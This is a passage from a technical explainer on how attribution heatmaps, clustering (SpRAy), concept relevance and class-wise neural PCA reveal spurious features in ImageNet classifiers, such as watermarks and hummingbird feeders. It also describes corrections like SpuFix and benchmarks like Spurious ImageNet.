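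Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, a_i is the activation of neuron i in the layer below, and w_ij is the weight between them. The sum over h covers all the neurons that feed neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.

In the toy koala classifier, the fur, leaves and bark contributed 6, 5 and 1 points, and the bias of −2 reduced the score to 10. LRP divides the 10 points in the same proportions, so the fur gets 10 × 6/12 = 5, the leaves get 4.17 and the bark gets 0.83.

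Suppose that two neurons in the layer below supply the leaf and bark features, one responding to green patches and the other to long edges. The next step down looks like this:

| Lower neuron | Share of leaf input | Relevance from leaves | Share of bark input | Relevance from bark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green patches | 80% | 3.33 | 20% | 0.17 | 3.50 |
| Long edges | 20% | 0.83 | 80% | 0.67 | 1.50 |

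The two totals add up to 5, the same as the leaf and bark features combined. Repeating this step through every layer produces the heatmap.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, the shares are 50 and −49. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher-vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues spread the relevance of each patch description evenly over the pixels of the patch, so its heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

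Different rules can divide the same score differently, and dividing the score does not measure what would happen without the notice. The researchers used the bright corner in the heatmap to decide where to look, then established that the notice mattered by removing it.

### Clustering the heatmaps of a class

Someone who looks at one heatmap with a bright corner cannot tell whether it is a quirk of that picture or a habit of the classifier. Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, and people overlook things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups:

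1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. The number of these neighbours is the logarithm of the number of pictures.
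4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next.
5. Divide the heatmaps into clusters and look at the pictures in each one.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal holds the total strength of each heatmap's links, and the other entries hold the strengths of the individual links with a minus sign. Each group of heatmaps with no links to the rest adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is still exactly zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue shows that there are two groups. Real heatmaps rarely separate completely, so the researchers look for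 this jump, called an eigengap.

The eigenvalues for the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and fourth. One of the four clusters contained pictures in which the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and another contained hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two contained the copyright notice, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy probably put the notice in two clusters because it compares positions, and the notice ends up in different places in the two formats.

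Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the notice, because it covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by colour and composition. The network's heatmaps formed a single dense cluster. Heatmap clusters are a dataset-level explanation because, unlike a single heatmap, they show which kinds of evidence a classifier uses for a class and for which pictures it uses each kind.

The researchers already knew about the notice from looking at heatmaps by hand, so finding it again was a fairly easy test for SpRAy. In a harder test, on the neural network, SpRAy found something the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes.

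The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue. One cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had high relevance along the top and bottom borders, which suggested that the network used these strips as evidence for "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by filling the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the average aeroplane score most, a plain random colour less, and sky blue least. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The strips are therefore a spurious feature for the network's aeroplane output neuron. The researchers expect the network to detect aeroplanes in empty skies, but a higher average score does not show how often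 that would happen.

### A search through ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but 1,000 would take too long. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the comparison for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For every class, they clustered the heatmaps in several ways and calculated how far apart the clusters were relative to the spread within them. They then ranked the classes by the average of this ratio across the clusterings, so that people could inspect the highest-ranked classes first.

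"Laptop" was a striking case, because of a cluster of nearly identical pictures. They showed the same computer-generated laptop lid from the same angle, each with a different pattern printed on it. Further down, the researchers found these features:

| Class | What the heatmaps highlighted |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Stole | The heads of mannequins wearing the stoles |
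| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, and a second watermark in Latin letters |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of the pieces |

The Chinese characters are the watermark that Li and colleagues later used for ImageNet-W. The jigsaw outlines are a more doubtful example because, in many of the pictures, they are the only thing that identifies the class, so one could equally call them part of the object.

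To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 highest classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. A very high score was a strong sign of a suspicious feature. Among the random and the lowest classes, the score predicted suspicious features little better than chance, and some of the lowest classes also had them. The suspicious cluster is not always the most distinct one in its class. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32. The upper bodies stood out only when the researchers clustered the relevance of neurons in a middle layer instead of the relevance of pixels.

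A test with handwritten digits showed another limitation of SpRAy. The researchers trained ten networks, each on a dataset in which a fifth of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. SpRAy detected most of the colours that the networks had learned to use, but it missed the one for the digit 8, although the network trained on coloured 8s often mistook other digits of that colour for an 8.

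Searching heatmaps may still work better than searching raw activations. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and searched the network's activations for outliers. The search separated the marked pictures from the others barely better than guessing (an AUROC just above 0.5). It worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other things that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as aeroplanes. The marked aeroplane pictures also contain a real aeroplane, so their activations are not very unusual.

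### Removing what the search found

Anders and colleagues tried two ways of making the VGG-16 ignore a feature. The first is to continue training with the feature added to pictures of all classes, so that it no longer predicts any of them. They then put the feature on every test picture. With jigsaw outlines, the corrected network's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, while accuracy collapsed in a network given the same extra training on unaltered pictures. The correction also clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons. It made little or no difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected the network to begin with.

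The second way needs no further training. As in the gorilla study, a linear classifier supplies a direction in the activations of one layer. Here the direction v, scaled to length 1, separates pictures with the feature from pictures without it. The network then replaces the activations a of every picture with

a + (v · z − v · a) v

where z is the average activation of the pictures without the feature. If a picture measures 7 along v and the average clean picture measures 1, this subtracts 6 along v and leaves everything else as it was.

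To test the correction, Anders and colleagues added the mannequin-head direction to the activations of pictures from 100 classes. The average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48 out of 1, and the score of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The correction brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. But a method that removes a direction will undo the addition of that same direction. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the direction represents only mannequin heads.

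They checked this with heatmaps, and it held in some layers but not in others. It failed for pictures of stoles with rounded corners. All of these pictures show the same person in the same blue stole, so the corners cannot be separated from the garment using these examples. In one layer, the correction mainly reduced the relevance of the stole and even increased that of the corners.

### From places in the picture to channels in the network

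A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there. High relevance on a bird's head could come from the colour of the eye, its shape or both. One way to investigate this is to aggregate the network's internal activations, as *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) did for a million pictures. It placed similar activations next to each other on a map, averaged those in each cell and synthesised a picture from each average. On the map for "wok", some of the pictures looked like noodles, and adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan could change the network's classification to "wok".

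An atlas shows what the network can represent, but not which of those features mattered for a particular answer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses LRP to find this out. LRP gives every hidden channel a relevance on its way to the pixels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps the relevance of one chosen channel in a layer, sets the others to zero, and continues downwards. In the toy koala classifier, choosing the leaf feature would leave 4.17 of the 10 points, and the heatmap would show only where those came from. To find out what a channel stands for, CRP collects the pictures in which the channel had the highest relevance, which can differ from the pictures that activate it most.

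Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine how a VGG-16 classified a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The pictures that most activated the channels involved showed white strokes of many kinds, while the pictures in which those channels were most relevant showed written characters. The network still recognised the safe after the 20 most relevant channels were switched off, so the watermark helped but was not decisive in this picture.

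They then looked up which other classes depended on one of these channels. The list included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and pictures in all of these classes had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. A search within one class would have found this only by luck, because the correlation is spread over many classes. The same channel also helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would make the network worse at recognising classes for which the channel is legitimately useful.

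### Whether explanations reveal what nobody suspects

The researchers in these cases were experts who were looking for faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a finished model would alert someone who did not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a mark (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other pictures changed its answer to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

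Four kinds of gradient-based heatmap were tested, with visual similarity measured on a scale where 1 means identical. For tagged dog pictures, the faulty networks' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The heatmaps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could hardly have told which kind of network had produced the heatmap. The blurred background was difficult to detect even for someone who knew about it.

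Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without the tag, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the fault. Those numbers are harder to interpret. The heatmaps for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. But a practitioner normally has just one network and no sound version to compare it with, and the differences may have nothing to do with the tag.

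A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gives more direct evidence. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw the most influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

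| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning about possible spurious features, people who saw explanations rated the faulty classifier 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations made them less enthusiastic about the classifier but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated it below the midpoint.

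*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations after all, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a black border around a picture had influenced the classifier. With CRP, participants recognised 89 per cent of the cases in which it had and 73 per cent of those in which it had not. With Integrated Gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues had also tested, the figures were 54 and 50 per cent, about as good as guessing, yet these participants were the most confident. Better explanations can evidently help, but everyone in this study knew about the border in advance.

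Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor SpRAy. SpRAy avoids part of their objection because it covers every picture of a class, including those with the copyright notice, and separates out the unusual group. A person still has to recognise what is wrong with that group. SpRAy is also likely to miss a blurred background, which has no fixed place in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues found their spurious features with neural PCA, which splits up the class score instead and does not depend on position in this way.

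### Neurons that match no expected label

Another way to look for unexpected features is to list the expected ones and inspect the rest. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this with the neurons of a ResNet-50. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, runs them through a version of CLIP, and averages the results to represent the neuron. Since CLIP matches pictures with text, a program can then compare each neuron with phrases such as "curved horns" or "palm tree". LRP scores show which neurons matter for a class.

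Some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched no phrase on the researchers' list better than they matched an empty text. The pictures for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often accompany oxen in ImageNet. The researchers did not need to suspect these correlations beforehand, but they did have to look at the pictures.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested this finding on generated pictures without oxen. Pictures with only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person almost always got lower ox scores than real ox photographs (AUROC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five classes in more than half of them. Testing one feature at a time would have underestimated the effect, as it did with UrbanCars. However, "ox" can be in the top five without being the classifier's answer, so this result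 does not quite make the combination a harmful spurious feature.

In all 26 other ImageNet classes examined, some of the relevant neurons matched a background or spurious concept. These included neurons that respond to snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver", and people with dark skin for "steel drum". The number of such neurons found depends partly on how complete the list of valid concepts is.

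## Hummingbirds and bird feeders, and the components of a class score

People can also judge directly whether a neuron responds to an object or to its background, for example to an ox or to the palm tree behind it. Singla and Feizi paid workers to make this judgement for 1,160 neuron-class pairs. They also tested pictures of band aids by adding noise to the fingers.

A ResNet-50 has about two million such combinations, so Singla and Feizi first selected the most influential ones. They defined the importance of penultimate feature j for class k as

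I_kj = w_kj × (average of f_j(x) over the training images that the network assigns to class k)

A feature's importance is the average number of points it adds to the class score. In the toy koala classifier, leaves with an average strength of 1.5 would have an importance of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 classes. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because people can more often recognise what its neurons respond to.

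For each combination, five workers saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies altered to activate it more. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The altered copies could settle doubtful cases. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the altered copy exaggerated only the wires. The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 combinations in 93 classes, including all five neurons for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

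Singla and Feizi then tested ordinary classifiers by adding noise to the regions that the heatmaps highlighted. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 per cent of the original photographs of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. On average across all the classes, four ordinary classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the object.

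The test does not include pictures of water without a drake, so it cannot show whether the water is a harmful feature. The heatmaps are also imprecise, and some of the noise may have fallen on the birds.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 combinations to be spurious, and these were spread across 357 classes.

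### Otters on land

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used these labels to sort the photographs in each class by how strongly they show its spurious features. For each spurious neuron, they subtracted the class average from its activation in a photograph and divided by the standard deviation. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an activation of 3 gives a value of 2. A photograph's "spuriosity" is the average of these values over the class's spurious neurons. Photographs of otters in water rank near the top of their class, and those of otters on land rank near the bottom.

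The "spurious gap" of a class is a classifier's accuracy on the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues measured it for 89 models. Averaged over the 357 classes, every model was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the photographs without the usual surroundings.

The variance of the gaps was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data influence this bias far more than the training method does. However, nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the study could not compare many different datasets. The CLIP models, which were trained on much more data, did better on low-spuriosity photographs than their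 accuracy on high-spuriosity ones predicted. Some of the gap may also have other causes, since an otter in an unusual place may be in an unusual pose.

In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the average gap was negative, so the usual surroundings made the classifiers less accurate. In an extreme case, "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs with the highest spuriosity, because these show much of the car and the classifiers chose one of ImageNet's car classes. About 64 per cent of the spurious features are part of the object in some other class, so such errors are not surprising.

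Moayeri and colleagues also used the rankings in a simple remedy. They further trained only the output neurons of five models, using the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This reduced the average gap to below 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Further training on random photographs from the same classes did not close the gap.

### Splitting the score within one class

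Both studies missed the hummingbird feeder, one of the clearest spurious features in ImageNet. People often photograph hummingbirds at feeders, which are usually red and hold sugar water. The workers judged five neurons for "hummingbird" and did not identify the feeder from any of them. Neuhaus and colleagues found it by looking at combinations of neurons, with a method they call class-wise neural PCA.

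PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Neuhaus and colleagues applied it to what each feature contributes to one class score. For class k, they multiplied every penultimate feature by its weight:

ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ f(x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, without adding up the products. The class score is the sum of the entries of ψ_k(x) plus the bias b_k.

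Let m_k be the average of these lists over all training images labelled k. The matrix

C_k = Σ_i (ψ_k(x_i) − m_k)(ψ_k(x_i) − m_k)ᵀ

describes how the contributions vary together around that average, where i runs over the same images. Its eigenvectors v_1, v_2 and so on are the principal components. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the first is the direction of greatest variation. A picture's deviation from the average is a sum of steps along these directions. Each step changes the class score by

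α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ_k(x) − m_k))

and the whole class score is

s_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (sum of the entries of m_k) + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every picture. The sum is exactly the original score, divided among components instead of neurons.

In an invented example, a hummingbird class has two neurons and four training pictures. The neurons' average contributions are 6 and 4, and the bias is −2, so the constant part of the score is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. The first component, (0.96, 0.28), separates pictures with a feeder from pictures without one, and its entries sum to 1.24. The second, (−0.28, 0.96), separates large birds from small ones, and its entries sum to 0.68.

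| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feeder component | Bird component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bird at a feeder | 10.1 | 7.8 | +6.2 | +1.7 | 15.9 |
| Small bird at a feeder | 11.5 | 3.0 | +6.2 | −1.7 | 12.5 |
| Large bird, no feeder | 0.5 | 5.0 | −6.2 | +1.7 | 3.5 |
| Small bird, no feeder | 1.9 | 0.2 | −6.2 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| New picture: feeder, no bird | 12.2 | 0.6 | +6.2 | −3.4 | 10.8 |

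The large bird at a feeder deviates from the average by 4.1 and 3.8. Its step along the first component is 0.96 × 4.1 + 0.28 × 3.8 = 5, which adds 5 × 1.24 = 6.2 points. Neuron 2 responds to both the bird and the feeder, but the components separate them. The empty feeder scores higher than either bird without a feeder.

### Forty-five seconds per class

The real network, an adversarially robust ResNet-50, has 2,048 components per class, and their meaning cannot be derived from the mathematics alone. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore synthesised a picture for each of the 128 components with the greatest variance. They started from a uniform grey image and took 200 steps towards a higher α_l, while limiting the total change to the image to prevent the extreme activations that can make such pictures misleading.

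The search increases only one component of the class score. If the resulting picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, this strongly suggests that the feeder is harmful. For each class, the researchers kept the ten components whose pictures received the highest probability for that class.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at the synthesised picture for each component, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. To count as spurious, a component had to meet three conditions:

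1. The synthesised picture mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
2. All five training images contain it.
3. The heatmaps mostly highlight something other than the class object.

The researcher marked 337 components, which took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 in 233 classes.

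For "hummingbird", the second component showed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the training images and found a feeder in about 15 per cent of them and part of one in another 15 per cent. (Researchers tracing "concept circuits" through a network found the feeder again in 2026.)

Requiring a robust network is a limitation, because few people use such networks in practice. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removed this requirement by searching among the outputs of an image generator instead of among all possible pixels. The resulting images look realistic for any classifier. For one neuron that Salient ImageNet lists as spurious for "fiddler crab", the images indicated that it responds to sand. As with other learned priors, though, the generator may add details that do not come from the classifier.

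### Why the most important neurons did not reveal the feeder

Singla and Feizi ranked neurons by their average contribution, which favours things that appear in most pictures of a class. Suppose a feeder adds 6 points to the score but appears in only 15 per cent of the pictures, so its average contribution is 0.9. A neuron for plumage that adds between 2 and 3 points in every picture would rank far above it, although the feeder causes much more variation. PCA ranks by variation, so it is more likely to find something that strongly affects the score in a minority of pictures.

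The most important neurons for a class also tend to duplicate each other. For "badger", the same five photographs most strongly activated three of the top five neurons. For "groom", four neurons had very similar photographs, yet the workers, by majority vote, labelled three of them spurious and one not. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the same network, three of the top five "groom" components corresponded one each to the bride, a ceiling with lights, and trees. Components are perpendicular to each other, so they overlap less, although two pairs of components for "lumbermill" still showed much the same thing.

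Perpendicular directions do not necessarily correspond to separate things in the world. The synthesised picture for the feeder component also contains features of red flowers, perhaps because hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers. Neural PCA may therefore have combined two related spurious features in this component.

Salient ImageNet's workers found 630 spurious combinations, while Neuhaus and colleagues found only 322 despite examining twice as many candidates per class. These totals are hard to compare because the two groups used different networks, and Neuhaus and colleagues were looking for harmful features and so set stricter conditions.

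### Graffiti without a freight train

Neuhaus and colleagues tested their findings on real photographs from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million. They sorted these by α_l and looked through the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not contain the class object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. Among the classes they report, the number of photographs kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

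Plants are a spurious class extension for "koala", as are feeders or red flowers for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal these, but it can reveal a spurious shared feature such as the fireboat's jet of water, because the test includes photographs of fountains.

The feeder causes both kinds of harm. The classifiers labelled an empty feeder "hummingbird", and they gave the same label to a feeder with bees on it, although the bees are visible and "bee" is an ImageNet class. Flowers are common in photographs of both bees and hummingbirds, but the flower-like feeder raises the score for "hummingbird" above the score for "bee". The classifiers made a similar mistake when they labelled a grasshopper among leaves "koala".

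In another test, Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs to contain more of a spurious feature. The edits for "freight car" added graffiti but no parts of a train, and the robust network changed its prediction to "freight car".

### Scores on Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues assembled Spurious ImageNet, the collection of 100 classes that includes "dumbbell", to compare classifiers. For each class, it has 75 photographs of one spurious feature, and two people confirmed that every photograph shows the feature without the class's object.

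A classifier should give these photographs a lower class probability than it gives real examples from the ImageNet validation set. The score is therefore the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC in the gorilla study. For "hummingbird", it is the chance that a random photograph of a hummingbird receives a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of a feeder or red flowers. A classifier that ignores the feature should score 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes. The next part explains SpuFix, a correction.

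| Classifier | Training images | Accuracy (%) | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
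| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 2 billion web images, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, and those below it are transformers or related designs. Training first on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet database, clearly helps, probably because it has classes for "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus", so a network learns to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. A ConvNeXt-L that keeps its ImageNet-21k output neurons scores higher still, at 0.943. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on the smaller set usually loses part of the gain. Their results include exceptions, such as a Swin-B transformer that rose from 0.808 to 0.877.

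Results for some classes were much worse than the averages. For the robust ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.279 for "flagpole" and 0.246 for "Band Aid", so the accompanying feature usually got a higher class probability than the object itself. Even for some networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the AUC was as low as about 0.5 for classes such as "bakery" and "wing".

A high AUC can also be misleading, since it depends only on the order of the probabilities. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L reached 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, but it still labelled more than 70 per cent of the handwriting photographs "quill", with slightly less confidence than it had in real quills. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the classifier gave the label "puck" to every photograph of ice hockey players without a visible puck. Neuhaus and colleagues think it never learned what a puck looks like, because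 the puck is so small in the training images, when it is visible at all.

### Classifiers that helped to choose their own test

Photographs entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four classifiers predicted the class: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The robust ResNet-50 also supplied the ranking by α_l. These networks were therefore tested largely on their own mistakes, which must partly explain the robust network's 0.630.

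Adversarial training may also explain some of it. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier research in which such training increased reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained models depend unusually heavily on the surroundings in which an object tends to appear.

The selection of photographs may also have affected the comparison between training sets. ConvNeXt-L improved by 0.107 with ImageNet-21k, but a smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four models used to choose the photographs, which could have lowered ConvNeXt-L's score without ImageNet-21k. ViT-B, which is not closely related to any of the four, improved by 0.067. The benefit of ImageNet-21k is probably real, and 0.067 may be a better estimate of its size.

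Because of the selection, the dataset also cannot be used to estimate how often classifiers mistake an ordinary feeder for a hummingbird. In a much smaller test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by canals and US flags, without using any classifier. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". This network evidently makes such errors often, but 30 photographs are too few for a precise estimate, and more accurate networks may make fewer mistakes.

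*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the dataset differently, to test methods meant to recognise when a picture shows none of the classes a network was trained on. Photographs of feeders or graffiti are hard for these methods because ordinary classifiers assign them to a familiar class.

### Cutting off the feeder's points

Once the components are known, removing a harmful feature is a matter of subtraction. SpuFix replaces the class score with

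s_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

where l runs only over the spurious components of class k. The correction needs no further training. A feeder can no longer add points, but any negative contribution stays.

In the invented example, SpuFix lowers the empty feeder's score from 10.8 to 4.6. The scores of the birds at feeders drop to 9.7 and 6.3, while those of the birds without feeders stay at 3.5 and 0.1. The empty feeder still scores higher than the birds without feeders because α_l measures the feeder relative to the average training picture, and half the pictures in the example contain a feeder. SpuFix removes only what exceeds that average. In the real class, fewer pictures contain a feeder, so less of its effect should remain.

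On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved it for 95 of the 100 classes. The AUC for "bookshop", whose spurious feature is storefronts, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.6 points. Some of that loss is arguably appropriate, because the cropped test pictures for classes such as "balance beam" and "puck" often do not show the object.

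The test photographs were chosen partly using the same components, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The 30 photographs collected without a classifier are a fairer test. On these, SpuFix reduced mistakes from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canal scenes and from seven to none for flags.

Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the correction to other networks. For each spurious component, they found the direction in the other network's weighted features that varied most closely with α_l across the training images of the class, then cut off its positive contribution in the same way. This improved every network with ImageNet output neurons, with almost no loss of accuracy, but usually by less than 0.02. The matched direction may capture only part of what the other network uses, and SpuFix cannot correct features that nobody has found. *Corner Cases* adds that it is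 less clear how well existing remedies work when the size and position of the object change.

### Searching with words instead of pictures

Neural PCA requires a person to look at pictures of every class. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automatic method, BEE, that compares an output neuron's weights with words.

This is possible because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space. Păduraru and colleagues left CLIP's features unchanged and trained one output neuron per ImageNet class on top of them. Each neuron's weights started as CLIP's representation of the class name and shifted during training. If firemen often appear with fire trucks, the "fire truck" weights should move closer to the representation of "firemen".

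To get a list of candidate concepts, they had another model write captions for the training images, extracted key phrases and removed the ones related to any class. About 368,000 phrases remained. The score of phrase c for class k is

w_k · M(c) − min_j (w_j · M(c))

where M(c) is CLIP's representation of the phrase and the minimum is over all classes. Subtracting the minimum favours phrases that match one class much better than some other class. For each class, BEE sorts the phrases by score and makes a cut where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

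Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the associations on 1,000 generated pictures per description. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions.

| Animal | Addition to the picture | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Class that the addition suggests | Predictions of that class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | Fire truck | 93.4 |
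| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | Crossword | 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster | 37.2 |

None of the suggested classes appeared in the pictures, so firefighters are clearly a harmful spurious feature for this classifier. The two dogs are a less clear case, because more than half of the predictions were neither the dog nor the suggested class. Other things in the scene, or a smaller dog, must also have affected the results. In a check with 40 pictures from another generator, adding a firefighter lowered accuracy on peafowl from 100 to 50 per cent, and the classifier labelled every picture it got wrong "fire truck".

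The same pictures also misled networks unrelated to CLIP. One ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl next to firemen in 30.1 per cent of the pictures. A ResNet-50 with newer weights, also trained on ImageNet, reached 80.1 per cent. The training method can therefore greatly affect how strongly a network relies on a feature, even if, as Moayeri and colleagues found, networks tend to have trouble with the same classes. Păduraru and colleagues report only accuracy for these networks, so it is uncertain how many of the mistaken labels were "fire truck".

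BEE's main advantage is that it can find an association without needing a photograph that breaks it. For example, it can link firemen to fire trucks even if every fireman in the dataset stands next to one. But a high score does not prove that two things appear together in the training images. The phrases that BEE ranks highest for "crossword" include "crochet squares" and "checkerboard" as well as "reading a newspaper". Crochet squares probably score highly because they look like a crossword grid. CLIP may also have associated crosswords with newspapers before any training on ImageNet. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating CLIP's earlier associations from those in ImageNet is an open problem, although the errors of the other networks suggest that ImageNet is at least partly responsible.

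The method can also find only what the captions mention and CLIP represents. A faint watermark might be missing from both.

### The hundred classes and newer models

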